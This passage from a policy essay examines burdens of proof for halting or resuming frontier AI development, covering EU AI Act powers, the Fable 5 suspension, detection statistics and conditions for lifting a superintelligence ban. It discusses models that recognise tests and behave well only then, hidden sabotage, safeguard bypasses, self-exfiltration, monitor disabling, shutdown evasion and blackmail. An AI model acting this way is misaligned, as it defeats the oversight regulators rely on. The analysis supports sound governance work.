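Scholefield and colleagues also let the institutes ask for safety cases showing that risk stays below a stated number. They cite the American nuclear regulator's goal that damage to a reactor's core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A number like that would define "unacceptable", which the treaty otherwise leaves to the institutes.

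It is also unclear which institute decides. The most revealing tests need deep access to the model, and an institute may get that only for models developed in its own country. Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes to recognise each other's results, but they offer no rule for cases where a British institute judges an American model too dangerous and the American institute disagrees. Each state carries out the pauses on its own territory, so the developer's home government would probably make the final decision.

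### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has an actual power of this kind. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, that article of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It comes at the end of a sequence:

1. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the Commission a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
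2. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.
3. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself.
4. Under Article 93, it can request measures.

The early steps need little evidence and place little burden on the provider. They also partly solve the problem of access, because the Commission can collect evidence that only the provider holds before it has to justify any drastic measure.

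The last step is less well designed. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission take three kinds of measure, if they are "necessary and appropriate". It can tell a provider to comply with its duties. It can demand steps to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, with no further condition.

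Read literally, the article requires the Commission to have better evidence to order a repair than to take the model off the market. The legislators can hardly have meant that. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect strong reasons for a recall. But neither the provider nor the official drafting the recall can tell from the article how strong those reasons must be. The evidence condition should apply to all measures aimed at risk, with the most demanding wording reserved for a recall.

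The power is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because a provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under Article 93(3), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a provider can also avoid an order by offering commitments to reduce the risk during a "structured dialogue". The Commission can make these binding and close the case, and then nobody has to prove either danger or safety. Article 93 sets no test for putting a recalled model back on sale.

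The power to restrict, withdraw or recall also covers only models on the market. Mitigation measures might apply during development, but the article doesn't mention stopping a training run.

| Clause | What someone must show | Who decides | How convincing | Before work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Article IV(2)(e) | "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviours | The technical body, unless the US or China vetoes | Monitoring "indicates" them | The technical body deems the run safe |
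| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | They "determine" it | Not stated |
| EU AI Act, mitigation measures | Systemic risk at EU level | The Commission | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | Work need not stop |
| EU AI Act, withdrawal or recall | Not stated | The Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Not stated |

### Rule-in and rule-out tests

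Under a rule-in test, work stops once someone has shown that it is dangerous, whereas under a rule-out test it stops unless someone has ruled out the danger. The treaty clause combines the two tests, and AI developers have had to choose between them in their own safety policies.

Anthropic used a rule-out test when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out this capability as clearly as it had for earlier models, although it hadn't established that Opus 4 had it.

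On 7 August 2026, OpenAI similarly said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, the top level of cyber capability in its safety framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. It designated the model Critical on 1 September. Under a rule-in test, work could have continued under the old controls for the 25 days in between.

In both cases the threshold triggered safeguards, and the developer still released the model. Astra's release began two days after the designation, with limits on access to its cyber capabilities. A developer can accept a strict rule-out test when failing it leads to more security and monitoring, and when its own staff decide whether the model has failed. A regulator that halted work whenever a model failed the same test would soon halt most frontier models. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute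 as saying that evaluations cannot currently provide confident assurance that a system is safe.

A regime can therefore use both tests. Doubt alone can justify extra monitoring, more tests or a locked-down computing environment, but a long halt needs some positive evidence of danger.

The two tests also call for different evidence. Righetti notes that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may be able to answer hard questions about viruses but unable to help an amateur produce one. A regulator could therefore start with cheap tests of knowledge, drop the inquiry if the model does badly, and save slow, expensive trials for models that do well.

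### Why danger is hard to prove

Suppose a model can break into a well-defended network, but succeeds in only 2 per cent of attempts. Fifty independent attempts have a 64 per cent chance of revealing the capability (1 − 0.98^50), and it takes about 150 to raise that to 95 per cent. Lower success rates require many more attempts.

| How often the capability appears | Found in 50 attempts | Found in 150 attempts | Found in 3,000 attempts |
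|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of attempts | 64% | 95% | Almost certainly |
| 0.1% of attempts | 5% | 14% | 95% |
| 0.01% of attempts | 0.5% | 1.5% | 26% |

If the regulator carries the burden of proof and can afford only 50 attempts, a model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has better than a one-in-three chance of going unnoticed. If the developer must instead rule out a 2 per cent success rate with 95 per cent confidence, 50 failed attempts aren't enough and it has to pay for another hundred. The extra attempts may be cheap if each is a single question, but very expensive if each takes the model several hours.

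A model that does something harmful in only 0.01 per cent of tasks will do it about 100 times a day if customers run a million tasks a day, yet 3,000 test runs would probably not reveal it.

The table also assumes that the testers know how to get the model's best performance. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's score. If the testers' prompts succeed once in a thousand attempts and a criminal's succeed once in fifty, the regulator will use the table's first row when she should use the second.

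Tests can also raise false alarms. Suppose a regulator gives a harmless model 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly signalling danger. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 per cent. A clause that halts work whenever any test signals danger will therefore stop many harmless projects, and more of them as the regulator adds tests. One remedy is to require a second, independent test before a long halt.

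A regulator can't prove that a model has crossed a danger threshold if the available tests can't measure that high. METR, one of the outside groups that found holes in OpenAI's safeguards, also estimates the longest task a model can complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. If a legislature wanted to halt work on any model that could handle a 40-hour task, those tests couldn't establish whether a strong model had crossed the line, so whichever side had the burden of proof, regulator or developer, would fail to meet it.

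#### Models that recognise tests

The arithmetic fails if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) showed that leading models could often tell test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human group and 50 per cent for guessing. The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they behave differently as a result. But developers have since released much stronger models, and a regulator can't safely assume that they are worse at recognising tests.

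Suppose a model would sabotage 2 per cent of real tasks, but recognises four tests in five and behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 0.4 per cent of tests. A regulator that runs 150 tests then has a 45 per cent chance of detecting the sabotage, compared with 95 per cent if the model couldn't recognise tests, and needs about 750 tests to get back to 95 per cent. If the model recognises every test, the regulator won't detect the sabotage however many tests it runs.

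A model's ability to recognise tests also weakens evidence of danger. If a model blackmails a fictional manager in a contrived scenario, its developer can argue that the model saw through the scenario and played along. The regulator then has to show that the model would do the same to a real manager. Test results, good or bad, therefore prove less than they seem to, which makes the case harder for whoever has the burden of proof.

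Records of real use can help, because a model is less likely to treat ordinary work as a test. A licence could require the developer to log what the model does for customers and give the regulator samples on request. The regulator could also compare how the model behaves when it seems to treat a run as a test and when it doesn't. If the developer hasn't kept the records needed for this, the law could presume that good test results are unreliable until the developer produces such records.

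### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. Anthropic had released it alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't immediately verify customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed the directive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

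The government hasn't had to defend its evidence in public. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, officials did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The article identifies a 2018 export control law as the likeliest basis. Under that law, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for any activity the department finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. "May involve" is a very low standard. If Just Security is right, the order moved the model back into a licence tier, where the company had to satisfy the government before it could resume.

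Most of what outsiders know about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down. Anthropic says the letter gave no details and officials at first offered only verbal evidence. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Fortune (2026) reports that a cybersecurity chief executive who saw the research said it wasn't geared toward offensive purposes.

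Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that government officials instead described the same finding as a way to give Fable the capabilities of Mythos. The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic argued that Fable gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, while the government was worried about the capabilities behind the safeguards.

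A tripwire clause should say whether the regulator must show that a model adds to the existing danger or only that it can do some harm. If she must show added danger, each developer can compare its model with the previous release, and the acceptable level of danger rises with every new model. The weaker test would let her halt almost any model. One solution is to compare models with a set of tools available on a stated date, and let the legislature move the date.

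The suspension ended on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, citing Reuters, reports that the company promised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick it would look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models.

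The filter addressed the evidence against Fable, but the promise about future models went beyond that evidence. A company that has lost its best product worldwide will agree to a lot to get it back, and nothing in the public record limited what the government could ask for. If the law had stated in advance what a developer must show to resume, such as that the reported technique no longer works, officials would have had less room to bargain.

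Anthropic's broader objection was to the standard. It thinks no developer can currently make a model that resists every attempt to get round its safeguards, so a rule that recalled models over a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That fairly describes what a rule-out test would do here. Anthropic also accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear statutory process. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale for how severe such bypasses are. The scale would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily people could find it. A regulator could use such a scale to define a tripwire, but the companies shouldn't have the final say on a scale used to decide when to stop their products.

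### Who should lose when the evidence is unclear

The Fable case is a good argument for making the regulator prove danger. Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Without published reasons, outsiders can neither confirm nor dismiss this speculation. A duty to show the evidence protects developers from officials who act out of hostility, under political pressure or on a misunderstanding, and it protects honest officials from accusations like this one.

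Developers who have met their licence conditions deserve some protection against having their work halted. They have spent money relying on the licence, and their customers may have built businesses on the model. The danger of abuse is greater under an international agreement, because an official who can halt work on weak evidence can halt a rival country's work. Requiring regulators to prove danger also gives them a reason to hire people with the expertise to do so.

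The argument against making a regulator prove her case before she can halt work is that the proof may come too late. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must halt work before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards they would also have to control how people use it, which takes more invasive measures. If a regulator needs three weeks to build a case against a five-week training run, she will have little left to stop, and the developer will hold an almost finished model. The detection arithmetic also makes her case harder to prove, as does any model that recognises her tests. She may then have to allow a model that she would have refused to license.

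A similar problem arises under drug and pesticide law when officials want to withdraw a product they approved. For AI, the regulator's burden of proof should probably rise with the length of the halt. The error-cost rule supports this, since it justified a month's pause at a 1 per cent probability of danger but a permanent refusal only at 10 per cent.

A law could let the regulator stop work for, say, 14 days on reasonable grounds to suspect one of a list of dangers, provided she gives the developer written reasons within a day. The developer would have to hand over logs, checkpoints and test results during that time, and the halt would continue for as long as it refused. The regulator would need stronger evidence to extend the halt beyond 14 days, and she couldn't order a second halt on the same facts.

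For the most serious warning signs, such as a model copying itself out of its test environment or disabling its monitor, the burden of proof could shift to the developer after the first 14 days. As with any reversed burden, the law would have to specify something the developer can actually prove, such as that it has found and fixed the cause.

Most short halts under such a rule would be mistakes in hindsight. If an official stops work at a 1 per cent probability of danger, about 99 of every 100 such halts will stop harmless work. Legislators should admit this when they pass the law, or the first few false alarms will discredit it. They could also compensate small companies for the lost time, although a regulator may become reluctant to halt work if the money comes from her own budget.

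Under these rules, the regulator could stop the model with the shutdown problem on the day she learned of the two incidents. The company would have to hand over its logs, which might show that a faulty test set-up caused both. If they didn't, and the legislature had put evading a shutdown command on the list of gravest signs, the model would stay off until the company found the cause. If it wasn't on the list, the model would be running again on day 15 unless the regulator had found something more.

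## What must be shown to lift the ban

A developer that wants to train above the cap can't apply for an ordinary licence. It has to wait until somebody persuades governments to loosen the ban. Most proposals describe the ban at length but cover this step in a sentence or two.

### Scientific consensus and public support

The best-known conditions for lifting a ban come from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is strong public buy-in. Supporters defend it as a statement of principle, so anyone drafting a law from it must specify who has to show that each condition is met, to whom, and how to measure it.

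As with any ban, the burden of proof falls on those who want to lift it. But a developer can't produce a scientific consensus itself, as it could a safety case. It can publish its evidence, but then it has to wait for thousands of outside scientists to change their minds.

A survey could measure whether researchers have reached consensus. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If a law had defined consensus as a majority of such researchers putting that chance below 10 per cent, the field would have met the condition in 2023, even though nobody knew how to control a superintelligence. If the law instead required nine researchers in ten to put the chance below 1 per cent, just over a tenth of them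 could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

To conclude that development "will be done safely", scientists must also predict how the developer will behave. They might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would follow it.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, described a simpler arrangement in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a recorded debate about the Statement. A company would have to convince independent experts with no money at stake that its system's benefits outweigh its harms, as drug companies do. The company would have the burden of proof, and the experts would decide. His opponent, Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, replied that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime. A panel can approve a system that most scientists consider unsafe, so much would depend on who chose its members.

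Public buy-in is easier to measure but also easier to manipulate. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reports an American poll in which 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which apparently counts everyone who didn't choose the status quo, including the undecided. People who want to lift the ban could interpret a poll just as generously. The law would have to set the question, the pollster and the required majority in advance, and specify which countries' publics count, since a superintelligence built in one country would affect the rest.

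Even the institute's own definitions differ. The Statement refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the wording in the press release is "most". A system that significantly outperformed all humans on 80 per cent of tasks would meet the press release's definition but probably not the Statement's.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Whether he is right depends on whether anyone could meet that demand.

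### Persuading both governments

In a conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues say their agreement describes what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. But their conditions for lifting the prohibition differ from the Statement's and do not include public support.

| Suggested condition | Evidence someone could offer | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the ends people intend | A list of problems and solutions | How many years, and who decides that a problem is solved |
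| An established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work | A survey or an expert panel | Which experts, and how large a majority |
| Strong controls on misuse and proliferation | Attacks on the safeguards, records of thefts and incidents | How strong |
| A globally monitored AI project | The project itself | What "due caution" requires of it |

Scher and colleagues add that leaders may also want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability. Each added condition makes the ban harder to lift. If leaders adopt five conditions, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of being met within 20 years, the chance that all five are met by then is about 17 per cent. Ball similarly expects that regulators would soon extend a rule meant to prevent catastrophe to require that a model cause no job losses, and that threatened industries would use the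 rule to block useful technology.

These conditions appear only in the commentary on the agreement. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect when the Executive Council reaches consensus. Anyone who wants to lift the ban must therefore persuade the United States, China and any country that later joins the Council. If each member independently had an 80 per cent chance of being convinced by the evidence, two members would both agree 64 per cent of the time, and ten would all agree 11 per cent of the time. Other countries can only send recommendations, which the Council can ignore.

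The two governments could also lift the ban without any evidence of safety. Scher and colleagues foresee that they might do so if leaders come to fear a secret superintelligence project more than an open one. To make proof necessary, a drafter could write the conditions into the articles and require the technical body to certify that they have been met before the Council votes.

There also seems to be an easier way to loosen the ban. Article XIII lets the technical body test models trained within the limits to find out whether the thresholds need to change. Under Article III, it can then change them itself unless a Council member vetoes the change. A government's silence blocks an amendment but not a change by the technical body, so the cap could rise in steps without either government ever approving an increase. A drafter could prevent this by requiring both governments to approve any increase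 in writing.

Even an unchanged cap can loosen over time as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a run at the 10^24 FLOP cap would produce what now takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, without anyone having had to prove anything. This is largely why they would restrict research into better algorithms. If algorithms improve despite the restrictions, whoever wants to preserve the ban's original strength has to persuade both governments to lower the cap permanently.

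### How other treaties end

The fullest study of these questions is *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) by Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich and Harvard. He uses "relaxation condition" for anything that must happen before a cap rises, and "termination condition" for anything that ends the agreement. He assumes a cap like MIRI's, signed by China and the NATO countries but not by a few weaker AI powers. He also assumes that members can't switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

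He looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties.

| Agreement | Duration | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years or so, then until a party gave two years' notice | Some parties broke it, and Japan gave notice |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many states don't recognise |
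| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Nobody has withdrawn, though members accuse each other of breaches |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | Open-ended, with a right to leave after four years | Nobody has withdrawn |
| START (1991) | 15 years, with extensions of five | The United States and Russia replaced it |
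| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | The parties extended it, Russia suspended its participation, and it has expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Open-ended, with a right to leave after three years | The United States gave notice, left, rejoined and gave notice again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Nobody has withdrawn, but no nuclear power ever joined |

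None of these treaties sets conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. A clause that lifts an AI ban once safety is proven would therefore be new.

The treaties do cover how a single country can leave, and that usually takes little proof. Several let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The departing country gives its reasons but judges for itself whether they are good enough. When the United States left the missile treaty, President Bush said the treaty hindered the government's ability to protect Americans from terrorists and rogue states.

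Article XV of the MIRI draft has the same formula but makes leaving almost pointless for a country that wants to build superintelligence. Before leaving, the country must give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and help inspectors certify that it can no longer build dangerous AI. After it leaves, other countries may still use force against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

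Finke recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal, because he is concerned with a different danger, a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would need to be free of the cap by then. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

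Countries might also want to leave because their view of the risk has changed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence serves a country's own interest. A new government that feared superintelligence less might decide that the moratorium no longer did so, even if nobody had shown that superintelligence was safe.

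### Grading the conditions

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition comes true only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
- **Verifiability:** whether the parties can tell without dispute that it has come true.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** how much freedom it leaves each country to change course.
- **Precedent:** whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

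He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. In this ranking, he assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from AI. The grades are his qualitative judgements.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
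| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions to be specified later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

Some campaigners propose a ban without any condition for lifting it. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, names none and sees no technical solution in sight for controlling superintelligence. Such a treaty could still end, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets parties end any treaty by unanimous consent. It also allows withdrawal after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, though only under strict conditions. Finke thinks that an outside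 country with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change.

The absence of incidents is a weak test of safety. Systems under a cap may behave well because they lack the capability to do much harm, so a decade without incidents would be little evidence about stronger systems. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could also cause incidents on purpose. Finke rates this condition as highly verifiable, which seems generous, since he also notes how hard it can be to tell whether an AI system or its user caused a particular harm.

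He gives a high grade for accuracy only to progress in preparedness, by which he means safety research together with society's ability to cope with advanced AI, for example through national plans for job losses. The parties could appoint an expert council to estimate how likely human extinction would be over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments may refuse to be bound by the estimate, because they weigh the risks differently from the experts and from each other. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether anyone can fully explain a capable model's outputs in terms of the concepts it computes with, but nobody has yet turned that research goal into a precise test.

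### Expiry dates

Nobody can yet specify the most accurate condition on Finke's list, so he recommends agreeing on it later. His model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research in 1985 and agreed on binding limits two years after that. Because AI develops much faster, he would impose the limits at once and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

During the agreement's five-year term, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the ban, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to accept these conditions, so that the organisation couldn't impose ones they considered too strict or too lax. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke also suggests that the consent of certain parties could be enough.

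Under the MIRI draft, whoever wants to lift the ban has to persuade every Council member. An expiry date would shift the burden of persuasion to whoever wants to keep the ban. If the United States and China are the only members whose consent matters, the two rules produce different results only when those countries disagree, in which case the ban would continue under the MIRI draft and lapse under an agreement that expires.

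| Rule | Both want to lift the ban | They disagree | Both want to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited duration, lifted by consensus | It ends | It stays | It stays |
| Expires unless both extend it | It ends | It ends | It stays |

A government that wants to build superintelligence could therefore reject every proposed condition for five years, refuse an extension and let the cap expire without having shown anything about safety. Finke ranks accuracy first but rates a fixed time limit low on accuracy, so this default fits badly with his own ranking. Under the error-cost rule, a drafter should choose it only if ending the ban too early would be no worse than keeping it too long.

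The expiry date also affects behaviour. Finke notes that developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing to expand, and that lobbyists would know exactly when to press governments.

His proposal still has advantages over a ban of unlimited duration. Governments may be more willing to sign a ban that ends, and a single member couldn't preserve one that everyone else considered obsolete. Supporters of the ban would also have a reason to pay for the research that the conditions depend on. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they think it might not be enough and want an agreement that can last for decades if necessary.

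The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example of a middle course. After 25 years, a conference had to decide whether to extend the treaty for a fixed period or indefinitely, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. An AI agreement could let either government demand a two-year extension, up to a fixed number of times. Alternatively, the cap could triple on the expiry date instead of disappearing, so that a deadlock would weaken the ban without ending it.

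### Whether tests could show safety

Suppose the parties agree that a system must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure each time someone uses it. Its developer runs many trials and sees no failure. If the true chance of failure is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

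(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, this gives np ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n. The developer can claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 only after about 30,000 trials without a failure.

| Claimed chance of failure | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

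If the developer repairs the system after a failure, it is strictly speaking testing a new system, and the count of trials starts again at zero. Long tasks make testing harder still, because thirty thousand week-long trials add up to about 575 years of running time, although a developer can run many copies at once.

A limit on the risk of each use may still allow too much risk overall. Suppose people will use the system a billion times and want less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that any of those uses ends in catastrophe. The chance for each use must then be below 1 in 10 trillion, and showing that would take 30 trillion trials. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the required evidence rises steeply between everyday reliability and the reliability that aviation achieves.

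The trials must also resemble real use, including by people who want the system to do harm. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues, who paid people to try to get past a model's safeguards. After about 3,000 hours, no tester had got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the public was allowed to try, several people managed it within five days.

Developers could not run a trial in which failure means losing human control, because a single failure might be irreversible. They would have to count something milder, such as attempts to leave a sealed computer, and then argue that a system that never makes such attempts won't seize control either.

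Trials on weaker systems avoid that danger, but the 3/n rule applies only to the system tested. Thirty thousand clean trials of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP set no statistical limit on the failure rate of one trained with 10^26. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where people couldn't recover from a failure. A weak model might never disable its monitor because it doesn't know how, while a stronger one could do it and might also recognise that it is being tested.

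A developer could test a series of models and look for a trend. If the failure rate fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 9,000 as the models grew, the developer could predict the rate for the next, larger model. The prediction holds as long as the larger model fails in the same ways as the smaller ones, and tests on the smaller models can't establish that.

### What theory and formal proof would add

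Tegmark argues that engineers establish the safety of dangerous machines by calculation, not by counting failures. In the debate with Ball, he pointed out that a nuclear company has to calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years before it may start building. Nobody can run a reactor for 30,000 years to check, so engineers work out the risk from what they know about how pumps, valves and fuel behave.

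Ball replied that regulators ask for positive statements about an aeroplane's parts, for instance that the turbine blades meet a chemical standard, rather than proof that it won't crash. He doubts that anyone can write equivalent statements for a system as general as an AI model. He has a point about current models, since nobody has a list of their parts with known failure rates. Barrett and colleagues think a safety argument can rest on direct measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but may have to rest on theory when uncertainty is extreme. The parties would then have to judge the theory.

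A formal proof would be much stronger. Finke outlines a plan by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro in which researchers extract the algorithm a neural network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and attach a proof that the code obeys stated rules. Such a proof could rule out a harmful output or put a limit on its probability. It would cover every input the rules describe, so nobody would need a representative sample. It would also help governments that distrust each other, because each could check the proof with its own software, and checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one.

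A proof can show only that a system follows the rules written for it. Mathematicians can work with a rule like "the program never sends data outside this building", but "the program never harms anyone" depends on facts about people and the world that no one has written down. Researchers also can't yet extract the whole algorithm from a large network, and Finke acknowledges that many AI developers consider provably safe AI out of reach. He suggests requiring proofs for a class of systems that would deliver a significant part of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. This would at least create a way to permit those systems, and the ban could remain for the rest.

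Officials in each government would still have to understand what they were approving. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-written safety documents can look coherent without anyone understanding them. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the evidence, reason from it, make predictions, challenge it and revise their views, and to record what they don't understand. They have worked through two scenarios but haven't yet tried the tests on decision-makers. If AI systems end up doing most of the alignment research, a duty like this could stop a government from lifting the ban based only on assurances from the systems it restricts.

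### Evidence from the banned system

Ball's main objection is that a ban "until proven safe" forbids the work needed to prove safety. He argued in the debate that to learn whether superintelligence is safe, you "have to build at least big parts of it" and study them in a constrained setting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, quotes him as saying that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had called for never building superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, who had assumed that the condition was there to win over people like Ball.

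Ball is right that a permanent ban doesn't have this problem. Miotti's proposal is consistent in that respect because it doesn't promise a way to lift the ban. The objection does apply to the Statement and to MIRI's agreement, but there are several replies to it.

According to Mowshowitz, Simeon, a critic of Ball, maintains that people can prove safety before building. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as with most technologies. That standard is easier to meet, but it doesn't answer Ball, because someone still has to estimate the remaining risk.

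Researchers can also learn a good deal without breaking the ban. Under the MIRI draft, they could keep studying existing models, many of them above the cap, and train new ones up to 10^24 FLOP with approval. The field could build the years-long record that Scher and colleagues ask for this way. A record based only on weaker systems would leave the worry that new kinds of failure appear later, and the agreement's limits on AI research might slow some safety work. Finke hopes the first years under a cap would show how much.

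Raising the cap in stages, with a condition for each rise, as Finke envisages, would shrink that gap. Going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in threefold steps would take seven rises, or about seven years with a year of testing after each. At every step, the evidence would have to carry over to a system trained with three times the compute instead of a thousand times. A dangerous ability could still appear within a single step, and better algorithms could make a step larger than the increase in compute suggests. The parties would therefore need to be able to lower the cap again quickly, but under the MIRI draft the Director-General can do so on his own for only thirty days.

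A supervised joint project could study a banned system directly while everyone else stayed under the cap. Ball fears that the group allowed to do this would become a monopoly, perhaps a "global governmental cartel". Scher and colleagues answer a similar charge by arguing that without an agreement, one to ten people at a private company would probably control superintelligence. Finke raises the more practical objection that such a project would need cooperation that may be unprecedented, and that if the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in force by not joining.

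Scher and colleagues list the joint project as a condition for lifting the restrictions, but it would be more useful earlier, as a source of the evidence for lifting them. Their draft offers a possible way to start, since it lets the technical body allow supervised runs above the cap for safety evaluations. Applicants would have to show that they could contain the system, which is easier to test than whether it is safe. Containment is still a demanding standard after the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and the standard would have to rise with each larger run. Either government can veto such an exception, so one that wanted a permanent ban could block the experiments that might end it. To prevent that, the agreement could require a government to name a specific weakness in the containment before it refuses.

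## How existing laws with mixed burdens have worked

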